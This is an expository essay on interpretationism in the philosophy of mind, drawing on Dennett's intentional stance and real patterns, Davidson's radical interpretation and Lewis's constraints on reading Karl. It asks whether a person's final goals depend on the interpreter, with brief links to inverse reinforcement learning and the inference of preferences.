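# Interpretationism and Whether a Person's Final Goals Depend on the Interpreter

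## What final goals are and what interpretationism says about them

Interpretationism, which some authors call interpretivism, is the view in the philosophy of mind that having a belief or desire consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. If the best account of what a man does and says includes a wish to become a doctor, he wishes to become a doctor, and nothing else needs to be true of him. The American philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed the best-known forms of the view in the second half of the twentieth century. It raises an awkward question about final goals, the things people want for their own sake. Are they facts about the person, or do they depend partly on the interpreter?

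Suppose a woman works overtime most weeks and spends the extra pay on concerts. When friends ask why she accepts the shifts, she says that tickets are expensive. The natural explanation is that she wants the money only for the music. But she also checks her bank balance more often than she needs to, and she seems pleased when it grows. Perhaps she has come to like having money a little for its own sake. Both explanations fit her working overtime and buying tickets. It would be hard to find out which one is right, and it is harder to say what about her would make it right. Philosophers disagree about the second question.

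A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake. Other writers call it a terminal goal, an intrinsic desire or an ultimate desire. An instrumental goal is something a person wants because she believes it leads to something else she wants. A goal can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. So the question about the overtime worker is whether she wants money merely as a means. The same entry also distinguishes means from instances. If the worker wants to hear live music, hearing a quartet on Friday is an instance of that goal, while her pay is a means to it.

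Money is an old example of a means that turns into an end. In *Utilitarianism*, his 1863 defence of the doctrine that happiness is the only ultimate good, Mill wrote that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that its worth lies in what it will buy. Yet many people come to want it for itself, and their wish to have it can keep growing while their wishes for the things it buys fade. Mill also counted music among the things people want for themselves, so the worker might have two final goals, music and money, though she reports only one. He thought this was a question of fact that careful self-observation could settle, with some help from observing other people. He also held that wanting a thing for itself is the same as finding it pleasant, so on his view, whether money is one of her final goals depends on whether merely having it pleases her.

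### Beliefs and desires explain in pairs

A desire usually explains an action only when combined with a belief. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) explain why a man called Franz goes out to Starbucks instead of staying in his office. He prefers to drink coffee, and he believes that Starbucks has some and the office has none. Neither state explains the trip on its own. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude, such as believing, wanting or fearing, towards a proposition, which is roughly a way the world might be. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes these attitudes as the central way people interpret and explain one another, and he thinks they are likely to be central for AI systems too.

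Pairs of this kind also support predictions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party, so his friends will expect him to stay away. The article also includes an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which John wants it to rain and believes that it will not rain unless he washes his car. Other things being equal, we can predict that John will try to wash his car, even though his belief is unreasonable.

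It is harder to work back from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas keep the water off. Someone who likes getting wet may hold the same belief and leave the umbrella at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) raises this as an objection to defining each belief by the behaviour that goes with it, and traces the objection at least as far back as Roderick Chisholm in 1957. Any such definition has to mention desires, which in turn can't be defined without mentioning beliefs.

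The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepted the circularity and defined belief and desire in terms of each other, in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025). For Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

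An observer therefore cannot work out the goals first and the beliefs afterwards, because what a person's behaviour indicates about her goals depends on what she believes. The observer needs a whole reading, which is a complete assignment of beliefs, goals and errors that is meant to make sense of what the person does. Suppose the overtime worker were convinced that her employer was about to give all the staff free season tickets. The same extra shifts could then hardly be for the music, and a liking for money would seem the better guess.

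### What would make an attribution true

Realists hold that a claim about what someone believes or wants is true when the right sort of state exists inside that person's head. In Fodor's version, to want something is to have in one's brain a physical representation of it, and for that representation to play the part in one's thinking that desires play. Philosophers sometimes talk of a "belief box" and a "desire box", though nobody expects a surgeon to find boxes. Fodor thought the representations were sentences in an inner language; others think they are more like maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief judges that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this general picture. (The label is a little unfair to the other side, since Dennett called his own position a milder sort of realism.)

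For a realist, the worker either has or lacks an inner state that represents her having money and moves her as desires do. Having that state would not show that money is a final goal, because instrumental desires are inner states too. The realist also needs a causal account of where the desire gets its force, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the usual one. A person who already wants music for its own sake, and who concludes that money would help her get it, comes to want money through that reasoning, which may be unconscious. Her desire for money is merely instrumental if it still rests entirely on such reasoning. But as Mill noticed, a desire that starts out instrumental can later stop depending on that reasoning.

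Interpretationists hold that a person's beliefs and desires depend on the correct reading of that person, whereas realists hold that they depend on inner states. Byrne's *Interpretivism*, a critical study of Dennett and Davidson, explains the idea using an imaginary Ideal Interpreter. A person believes or wants something if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to say so. The interpreter never loses concentration and makes no mistakes about the physical facts. In the version Byrne builds for Dennett, she can study films of the person from every angle and in close detail. She cannot start with a list of the person's beliefs and desires, because that would make the definition empty. Dennett treats the reading that predicts best as the correct one, while Davidson relies on charity, the rule that a correct reading makes the person's beliefs largely true and their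 wants and choices largely reasonable.

Interpretationism can account for the example of money and music without a mechanism. If an interpreter already takes the worker to want music for its own sake and to believe that money makes concerts more likely, she should say that the worker wants money instrumentally. If a separate love of money adds nothing to the best overall interpretation, the worker has no such love. Neither Dennett nor Davidson thinks the interpreter has to examine the worker's brain to check.

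Under interpretationism, people can still be wrong about someone's final goals. Byrne compares the view with a theory of ethics on which a state of affairs is good if and only if an Impartial Observer would judge it good. On that theory, anyone who disagrees with the Impartial Observer is wrong. Similarly, a neighbour who takes the overtime worker for a miser can be wrong about her, even though the standard of correctness refers to an interpreter. Dennett once reserved the word "interpretationism" for a looser doctrine, which he said that he did not hold, on which asking whether a man has a certain belief is like asking whether he has style or talent.

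Versions of interpretationism also differ in how much they claim. Byrne takes the view to say that the facts about a person's mind always match the ideal interpreter's verdict, and he denies that it explains what those facts consist in. One of his reasons is that the interpreter has beliefs herself, so the account takes some facts about belief for granted. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report, the philosopher William Child distinguishes a stronger, "constitutive" version, on which having a belief amounts to being suitably interpretable as having it. Only the constitutive version directly addresses the puzzle about the overtime worker, which was what would make an answer true.

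Dispositionalists hold that to believe or want something is to have suitable tendencies to act and, on the more liberal versions, to think and feel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the versions that leave out conscious feeling very close to interpretationism, since on both views what someone believes and wants depends on how they would act across many circumstances, and neither view requires any particular internal structure.

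An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how interpretationism differs from realism. A being called Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. Nobody knows what he has in place of a brain. An interpretationist can say, just from how Rudolfo lives, that he knows when tax returns are due. A realist may well say the same, but would be guessing about what is inside him.

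Eliminativists say that nothing makes these attributions true, because there are no beliefs or desires. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and a radically false one. He objected that it doesn't explain sleep or mental illness, that it has stagnated, and that its categories show no sign of matching those of brain science. Defenders answer that a theory can succeed in its own area without explaining everything about the mind, and that a successful theory doesn't need revision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls any prediction about whether the categories will match little more than an empirical bet. If Churchland is right, the overtime worker has no desires, so there is no fact about whether the worker wants money for itself.

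Some people would keep talking about wants while dropping most of the commitment to their being real. Instrumentalists about belief say that attributions are useful although no definite facts underlie them, or that beliefs are real only in the way the equator is real. A stricter view has a long history in economics. Dietrich and List describe (and reject) the position of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that the content of an economic theory is exhausted by what it implies about choices, so that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Applied to the overtime worker, this would mean that if "only for the music" and "partly for itself" implied the same choices in every situation she could ever face, they would not differ in content. Dietrich and List reply that a theory's evidence is different from its subject matter. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots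 they dig up as evidence for theories about how people lived.

### The same problem in formal dress

In research on how machines can learn what people want, a *policy* specifies what an agent does in every possible situation. The worker's policy covers the shifts she accepts and the tickets she buys, and also what she would do if the concert hall burned down. A *reward function* formally represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each state of the world or each action, with higher numbers being better. The *planner* is the process that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes as part of the planner. A perfect planner would find the policy that earns the most reward, but a human planner can fall short because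 people forget things and act on false beliefs.

Reward plays roughly the role of desire here, and the planner plays the role of belief and reasoning, so the reward we attribute to someone again depends on what we assume about her beliefs and reasoning. Suppose the worker buys a ticket for a band and leaves after two songs. She may have wanted to hear only two songs, or she may have wanted a good evening and chosen badly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we can infer a person's reward function from her behaviour only if we assume something about her planner.

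*Discounting* means counting a reward for less the later it arrives. Someone who discounts by a tenth per week treats a dinner next week as worth nine tenths of the same dinner tonight. Researchers use "value" for the sum of the discounted rewards likely to follow from a situation, which is different from reward itself. The worker's pay packet has high value on either account of her, since concerts follow from it. The two accounts differ on whether it also carries any reward of its own.

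*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the method of inferring a reward function from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In an example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, engineers use a program to infer from recordings of human driving how much weight each feature of the driving should have in the reward, instead of guessing the weights themselves. A car could then look for its own policy that does well under that reward.

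Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, which amounts to assuming a perfect planner. Even so, they found that many reward functions fit any given policy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything, so every policy is optimal, including whatever the person does. To choose among the reward functions that fit, they preferred those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

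A *value learner* is a machine that infers what people want from what they do or say, and acts on it ("value" has its everyday sense here). *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant of this kind that watches a woman called Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant to the overtime worker would face a similar choice between finding her more shifts and finding her cheaper tickets.

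## Dennett on goals as predictive patterns

Dennett would settle the question about the overtime worker by asking which interpretation of her best predicts her behavior. He developed this idea by thinking about how to play against a chess computer. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict the computer's next move and called them stances.

A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the machine's reply by applying the laws of physics to the state of its circuits, tracing the effects of her move through the whole computer. This would work in principle, but the calculation is hopelessly long, and people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns ("it isn't plugged in"). From the *design stance*, she ignores the circuits and assumes that the machine will do what its designers meant it to do. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions to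 the reply. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. She can instead take the *intentional stance* and treat the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She supposes that it wants to checkmate her and knows where the pieces are, works out its best move, and expects it to make that move.

The machine's goals form a weighted hierarchy, with checkmate at the top and aims such as winning pieces further down. The player knows what belongs at the top because the rules of chess define winning. Someone interpreting a person has no such rules, so she needs another way to decide which goals belong at the top.

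### A rule for desires

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the steps by which an interpreter predicts what a person will do. She first decides to treat him as a rational agent. She then works out what he ought to believe, given his place in the world and his purposes, and what he ought to want. Finally, she predicts that he will act to further his goals in light of his beliefs. As a working rule, she attributes to him all the truths that bear on his interests and that his experience has made available to him. She starts by assuming he is perfectly rational and assumes less rationality when she has to.

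Dennett's rule for desires in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981) is that a system wants what it ought to want, given its biological needs and the most workable ways of meeting them. Creatures that evolved naturally therefore want to survive and procreate, "and hence desire food, security, health, sex, wealth, power, influence". They also want whatever local arrangements seem to them to help. The philosopher Stephen Stich quotes this passage in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), an essay he first wrote in the early 1980s.

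Everything after that "hence" is a means. The interpreter starts from needs and derives the other desires from them, using the creature's beliefs about what leads to what. In *True Believers* Dennett lists the most basic desires as survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and remarks that mentioning any one of them usually ends the "Why?" game. For example, a worker might take an extra shift for the money, want the money for concert tickets, and go to concerts because she enjoys them. Few people would then ask why she wants to enjoy herself.

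So an interpreter who follows the rule has a list of final goals before she has watched anyone do anything. Dennett defended this starting point in 1971 with the example of unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. If they evolved by natural selection, a visitor can work out what endangers and what helps them, and estimate which goals would best serve their survival and propagation. She still has to attribute beliefs and desires together, and she can rely only on the creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour and the assumption that evolution has designed them well. The rule works the same way for a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. The interpreter classifies its desire for this piece of cheese under a general desire to eat, and expects it to head for the cheese.

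Dennett's two lists do not quite agree. Food is a means to survival on one list and a basic desire on the other. He may have been writing loosely, but the difference does not affect his predictions, since a hungry man heads for the kitchen either way. Wealth is a derived desire on the first list and missing from the second, so the default interpretation of the overtime worker is the one her friends would give, that she wants money for what it buys. Dennett allows for exceptions, but says that bizarre and harmful desires, like false beliefs, need a special story to explain them. Presumably a miser's love of money would need one too.

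Dennett thinks that nobody could attribute to a diner the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy unless he had asked for them. But he also thinks that putting a desire into words can make it more exact than it was. In his example, a customer orders some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Once a person has declared a precise wish, he also has an interest in getting exactly that. When the worker explains her shifts by the price of tickets, her remark is good evidence of her motives, but they may have been less definite before she spoke.

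### What makes a pattern real

We can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. He disqualifies the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance yields predictions that we could not otherwise make.

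Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with an objection to this answer. Suppose there are Martians who are such good physicists that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can calculate the closing figures of the New York stock market days in advance by tracking particles, without assuming that anybody wants anything. If people count as having beliefs and desires only because the intentional stance is useful to limited minds like ours, then for the Martians we would seem to have none.

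Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something that is really there. They can predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone and hear her say that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating the whole journey, including how the driver brakes to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away.

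The Martians miss a pattern, and Dennett (1991) explains in *Real Patterns* what makes a pattern real. He printed six rectangular frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, making five black squares that he calls "bar code". It then added varying amounts of random noise. The squares are almost perfect in frame D and still visible in frame A, where a quarter of the dots are noise, but frame F looks like pure static.

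Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend. She can always send the *bit map*, which lists the colour of every dot in order and takes 900 bits, one per dot. For frame D, she could instead send the rule for bar code with a short list of exceptions, which takes far fewer bits. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that has no description shorter than itself. The data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map.

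Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so a plain list of exceptions stops saving space once about ninety dots are wrong. Frame A has more than twice that many wrong dots, but information theory allows a more efficient code for the errors, which needs about 0.81 bits per dot when a quarter of the dots are wrong. The frame then takes roughly 730 bits, plus a few for the bar-code rule, so the pattern in frame A is still real by Dennett's test. When half the dots are wrong, no saving remains.

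A shorter description can exist even if nobody can think of it. Dennett points out that if someone rewrote frame B as letters and digits, with one symbol for every four dots, the data would be the same but the bars would no longer be visible. Skilled chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, while beginners can't, but the experts lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. An observer may therefore need the right eyes, training or interests to find a pattern that already exists. The Martians miss the pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour because they lack the interest.

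Treating a system as having goals can greatly reduce the calculation needed to predict it. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off. A single rule fixes each cell's next state from the number of its neighbours that are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer who recognised it could predict what happened next by looking for White's best move, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps.

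### From Fodor to Churchland

Dennett uses this account to place five philosophers on a scale that runs from strong realism to the denial that beliefs exist. Fodor is at the realist end, holding what Dennett calls "industrial-strength" Realism. For Fodor, the pattern we see in someone's behaviour is real only if the same pattern exists, more cleanly, among structures in the brain. The six frames fit his view well, because the program made perfect bars before it added the noise.

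But sharp edges can also come from a blurry source. Dennett made another set of frames by scattering black dots most thickly around five centres. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a column and gave them all the colour of the majority, until something like bars emerged. He and Churchland suspect that people's wants similarly look clear-cut because speakers have to put a messy inner state into separate words. If they are right, "only for the music" may make a messy state sound clear-cut.

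Davidson doesn't require a matching pattern in the brain. He compares two equally good readings of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett calls his own realism milder because he thinks two such readings can lead to different predictions about what a person will do. In his example, two observers differ in their predictions about a woman called Ella.

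As Dennett describes him, the American philosopher Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Rorty might attribute the apparent success of everyday psychology to mutual encouragement among its practitioners. Dennett thinks this would leave Rorty unable to distinguish everyday psychology from astrology. Astrologers also see intricate patterns, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them.

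Churchland, at the opposite end from Fodor, admires the predictive power of everyday psychology but expects brain science to find a pattern so much better that people will give up the old one. Dennett grants that a finer description would predict more, but says it might be so long and hard to use that it would hardly improve on the bit map. He claims only that Churchland and Fodor have both gone well beyond the evidence, not that he has refuted them.

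### When final goals shorten the description

Dennett applies his test to whole interpretations of a person. One can also apply it to the division between final and derived goals, by asking when a few final goals describe a life more briefly than a list of wants with no such division.

Jonathan Bennett, who broadly agrees with Dennett, says in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) that we should explain behaviour by goals only when the goals unite episodes that otherwise have little in common. An animal might respond to various smells and sounds by running, swimming, climbing or killing. These episodes share no single stimulus or movement, but in each the animal does something likely to get it food. A list of separate wants, one for each occasion, wouldn't help us predict what the animal will do when a new sign shows that there is food underground. If we attribute to it the goal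 of getting food, we can predict that it will dig, provided that evolution or learning has equipped it to do so.

Bennett contrasts this animal with one that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One sentence describes everything this second animal does. Adding that it wants food and believes waving will bring some makes the description longer without predicting anything more.

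The same comparison works for people. Suppose a man takes evening classes in chemistry, sells his car, stops going out on weekdays and moves to a town with a medical school. A flat list needs four entries. If he wants to become a doctor, all four follow from that goal and some ordinary beliefs about training and money. The goal also lets an interpreter predict that he will drop the classes if the school stops requiring chemistry. How much the goal shortens the description depends on how ordinary those beliefs are. Dennett's rule for beliefs already has the interpreter credit the man with the truths that matter to him, so she can use them without adding to the description. If each of the four followed only from its own peculiar belief, she would have to list those beliefs too, and the description would be no shorter.

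Suppose a retired man grows dahlias, does crosswords and follows cricket. An interpreter could make entertainment his final goal and treat the three pastimes as ways of getting it. But she would still have to list all three, since a general goal of entertainment doesn't predict dahlias in particular. Treating the pastimes themselves as his final goals makes the list one entry shorter. Adding entertainment would be justified only if it predicted something further, for example that he would take up bowls once his knees were too bad for gardening.

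Giving the man the single final goal of living exactly the life he lives would not shorten the description, because spelling out that goal would take as long as describing the life. Dennett considers a similar trick with the frames, which is to give each one a name and send only the name. The trick fails because a general system needs a name for every possible 900-dot frame, and most of those names would have to be about as long as the bit map.

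The overtime worker is harder to decide than any of these cases. An interpreter who adds a slight love of money to her final goals has a longer list, but can predict some of the occasions when she checks her bank balance. An interpreter who leaves it out has to treat those checks as noise. Dennett describes two people betting on a series of dots, one using a simple pattern with many errors and the other a complicated pattern with few. Both can get rich, and there may be no ground for calling either of them wrong. By his standard, a love of money could belong to one real pattern in the worker's behaviour and be absent from another. We can't settle the matter by choosing the simplest reading, because Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that simplicity does not single one out.

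### Wanting what one ought to want

Stich objects that Dennett's rule describes an ideal agent and not actual people. In one of his examples, a man knows that a taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a chocolate bar at the checkout and eats it. Another man collects spiders, though he doesn't find them pretty and they are worth nothing. He dislikes hot weather, yet he spends his holiday in Nevada looking for a desert species. It is hard to maintain that either man ought to want what he wants. If people have only the desires they ought to have, the first man doesn't want the chocolate and the second doesn't want the spider, which is absurd.

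Stich argues that evolution doesn't guarantee rationality, because natural selection favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true or rational. An animal that fell ill after eating something may do best to treat everything similar as poison, even if much of it is safe. Stich also doubts that anybody knows what "ought to want" means here, for example whether a man or a frog ought to want as many offspring as possible.

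Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The tougher one is that when people seem irrational, we first look for information they lacked or goals we had overlooked, and in extreme cases give up the intentional stance. Stich answers with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little change. The boy is probably just bad at sums, and nobody's first thought is that he wants to cheat or believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents.

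Dennett's milder reply, which Stich quotes from *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, is that people do not deduce their neighbours' behaviour from pure reason "like mad Leibnizians". He accepts that interpreters learn from experience what people tend to want, and that what they learn adds to the rule and sometimes corrects it. But he insists that this knowledge rests on a framework of what a rational agent ought to believe and want.

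The milder reply seems good enough as an account of prediction. In *True Believers*, Dennett's test of what someone believes is which interpretation best predicts their behaviour, and by the same test the man at the checkout wants the chocolate. The reply helps less with final goals. Once the interpreter has learned from experience that the collector wants the spider, she still has to decide whether he wants it for its own sake or for entertainment. If both answers predict the same behaviour, she can choose between them only by going back to the framework, and so to an idea of what people ought to want.

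Stich would do without that idea. On his account of belief, interpreters compare other people with themselves rather than with an ideal. If this is also true of desires, an interpreter who collects beetles might stop asking "Why?" when she gets to the spiders, while someone with no such hobby would keep asking.

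## Davidson and Lewis on charity and what people ultimately want

Davidson thought every interpreter has to rely on her own values but can still reach objectively correct conclusions. He reached this view by asking how anyone could come to understand a stranger from scratch.

### Three unknowns

*Radical interpretation* is the task of working out what a person believes, wants and means by his words, starting with no knowledge of any of these. Davidson adapted the idea from his mentor, the American philosopher W. V. Quine, whose best-known example appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. A rabbit runs past a linguist and a speaker of an unknown language, and the speaker cries "Gavagai!" The linguist can't be sure that he means "rabbit", because what he says depends on his beliefs as well as on what his words mean. He may have meant "hedgehog" and mistaken the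 animal. She could work out what he meant if she knew what he believed, or what he believed if she knew what he meant, but she knows neither.

The interpreter starts with charity, assuming that the speaker believes what she would believe in his place. Here that is that a rabbit has just run past, so she tentatively translates his word as "rabbit". She also assumes that he reasons more or less logically. Without such assumptions, she could give his words any meaning by inventing a suitable mistake for him. Once she understands much of his language, she can discover real mistakes, for instance that he takes hedgehogs for rabbits in poor light.

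In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) distinguishes the principle of charity from the moral advice to look for generous interpretations of people's motives. We can choose whether to follow that advice only after we have made sense of what those people believe and want.

The third thing the interpreter doesn't know is what the speaker wants. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), Davidson proposes that the interpreter start with preferences, observing which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true before knowing what either means. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, shows how much the interpreter could learn from this.

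Davidson's example is a climber who wants to see into the next valley. The easier of two mountains may or may not give him the view, and the harder one certainly will. Suppose an easy climb with the view is worth 1 to him, the hard climb is worth 1/2, and an easy climb without the view is worth 0. If he thinks the easy mountain has a probability *p* of giving him the view, climbing it is worth *p* to him on average, and he will choose it when *p* is greater than 1/2. So an observer who knows how much he values each outcome can tell from his choice whether he thinks the easy mountain will probably give him the view.

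The interpreter doesn't know the values in advance, so Davidson adapts the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory. Jeffrey starts from preferences among propositions, and Davidson replaces the propositions with sentences the interpreter doesn't yet understand. Someone might be equally glad to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that she will find a quarter in the street. But she would mind a war far more than not finding a quarter. Davidson's explanation is that she already expects peace but not the quarter. In Jeffrey's theory, news she is already certain of is worth zero, and so is the probability-weighted average of the values of a sentence and its denial. Suppose each piece of good news is worth 1 to her. If she gives peace a probability of 0.99, then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × *w* = 0, so war is worth −99. If she gives the quarter a probability of 0.01, not finding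 it is worth only about −0.01. Her preferences therefore show how strongly she believes each sentence.

An interpreter who can measure belief in this way may notice that rain makes the speaker confident of a certain sentence, and guess that the sentence means that it is raining. Davidson wants to show that the three unknowns can be solved for, starting from what people prefer. He does not claim that anybody learns a language this way.

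But decision theory only restricts how preferences fit together. By its standards, it is irrational to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, but a person can rationally rank mud above everything else if his preferences are consistent. Davidson needed a further argument to show that people share values.

### From shared beliefs to shared values

Davidson develops the argument over several essays, mainly "Expressing Evaluations" and "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values". It goes roughly as follows:

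1. To say what a person wants, an interpreter must match his want with a sentence of her own.
2. Her sentence means what it does because of its role in her own beliefs, wants and actions. If the match is right, his want must have a similar role in his life.
3. In the simplest cases, wants are about the things that cause them. She can identify what he wants only by finding things that affect them both, and assuming that they affect him much as they affect her.
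4. What any one want is about depends on many other beliefs and wants, so she has to find similarities across much of his mind.
5. Therefore, anyone she can interpret shares many of her values.

Davidson regards this conclusion as part of what we mean by belief and desire, and not as a lucky fact about human beings.

It is hard to deny that an interpreter must use her own sentences, since she has no others. It is less clear that a want must have a similar role in her life and in the life of the person she interprets. A woman who has never wanted a cigarette can understand that her brother wants one. She needs to know what cigarettes are and how people behave when they crave something, but she doesn't need to have the craving herself. Davidson can reply that the similarity only has to hold overall. He allows that an interpreter may sometimes have to describe a man as pleased by something she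 hates. But the more exceptions he allows, the more the similarity seems to consist of shared beliefs.

The claim about causes also works better for beliefs than for desires. Two people standing in the rain will usually both believe that it is raining, but a plate of raw eel may make one of them hungry and the other sick. People also often want things that don't exist yet. Next month's concert can't have caused the overtime worker's wish to hear it, although earlier concerts may have. Davidson himself says only that we should presume similar causes lead to similar evaluations, and that other considerations often override this presumption.

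Pascal Engel, writing in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), doubts that wants depend on one another as closely as beliefs do. Someone who believes that a cloud is passing over the sun presumably also believes that opaque objects can block light, but someone who wants an ice cream need not want a strawberry one. Engel concludes that the argument can work only for "enlightened" desires, which involve a belief that something is good. That would exclude many cravings and whims, some of which are surely final goals.

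Engel also finds it unclear which values people are supposed to share. They might be basic needs such as food and security, or ideals such as justice and freedom. A further difficulty is that two people could share nearly all their wants and still differ in their final goals. The overtime worker and her interpreter might both want money, music and sleep, and even rank them in the same order, while only one of them wants money for its own sake. Davidson includes "what is valuable in itself" among the norms an interpreter brings to her task, but his argument gives no special place to final goals, so it doesn't rule out such a difference.

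In "The Objectivity of Values", Davidson argues that two people really disagree about whether an act is good only if they have the same act, and the same aspects of it, in mind. To establish that they do, an interpreter has to find standards that they share, and those standards also determine who is right. If she can't explain a difference between them by ignorance or confusion, he takes this as a sign that she has misinterpreted at least one of them. He therefore expects well-informed people who fully understand one another to agree on basic values.

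This seems too quick because, as Engel points out, the standards for settling a dispute about justice are themselves evaluative, so people can disagree about them too. It is also uncertain how closely Davidson meant to tie wants to judgements of value. Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen defend an interpretation on which the two are closely connected. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, suspects that Davidson instead held a sophisticated version of David Hume's view, with wants understood roughly as decision theory describes them.

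Davidson's argument makes it plausible that an interpreter must have a good deal in common with the person she interprets, but it doesn't show that they must share any particular final goal. Davidson more or less accepts this, since he says that the limits on intelligible differences in preference are vague and don't single out particular attitudes.

### Lewis and the facts about Karl

David Lewis put more weight on final goals than Davidson did. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the charge of every particle in his body, and must work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means. As Chalmers notes, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on.

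Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, rather than how we could find out about Karl. He uses the all-knowing interpreter only to make this question vivid. He assumes that two physically identical people could not differ in what they want, or at least that nothing besides the physical facts could settle what they want.

He proposes six constraints on a correct reading of Karl. Four of them mostly concern language:

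- Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to speak truthfully, and expect this of one another.
- A finite and fairly simple set of rules should give the meanings of his sentences.
- His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- His beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis states it in terms of expected utility, which is the average value to Karl of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. What Karl does at any moment should have at least as much expected utility as anything else he could have done then. If his arm goes up, for example, the reason might be that he wants a taxi and believes that a driver will see him.

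But he might also want to frighten the pigeons, or just want his arm to be in the air. For any movement, we can invent a desire that makes it reasonable. Similarly, Adrian Piper argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that, on one way of applying Lewis's principles, anything Karl did would trivially confirm them. The constraint rules anything out only if something else limits the desires we may attribute to him.

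Lewis's Principle of Charity is meant to supply that limit. An interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and wanting what he ought to want. Lewis prefers a version that allows for the different life Karl has led over a cruder one that gives Karl our own beliefs and desires. On Lewis's version, a single method of learning from evidence must lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. A single system of "basic intrinsic values" must also produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when combined with his.

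Basic intrinsic values are, in effect, final goals. Suppose Karl eats a spoonful of clay every morning. We don't want to eat clay, but if Karl believes it prevents stomach pain, he may share our final goal of avoiding pain and differ from us only in his beliefs. So under Lewis's version of charity, people's instrumental goals can differ as much as their beliefs do, while their final goals stay similar. Final goals need not be identical, because Lewis accepts that upbringing can change basic values too, such as whether Karl likes raw eel.

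This is a stronger claim about final goals than Davidson's, and Lewis defends it differently. He takes his constraints from the common-sense theory of persons, a set of platitudes that he thinks defines words such as "belief" and "desire". If Karl has desires at all, they must more or less fit those platitudes. But common sense may not expect people to be so similar in what they ultimately want. Most of us have met someone whose passion for model railways we couldn't explain by any unusual belief.

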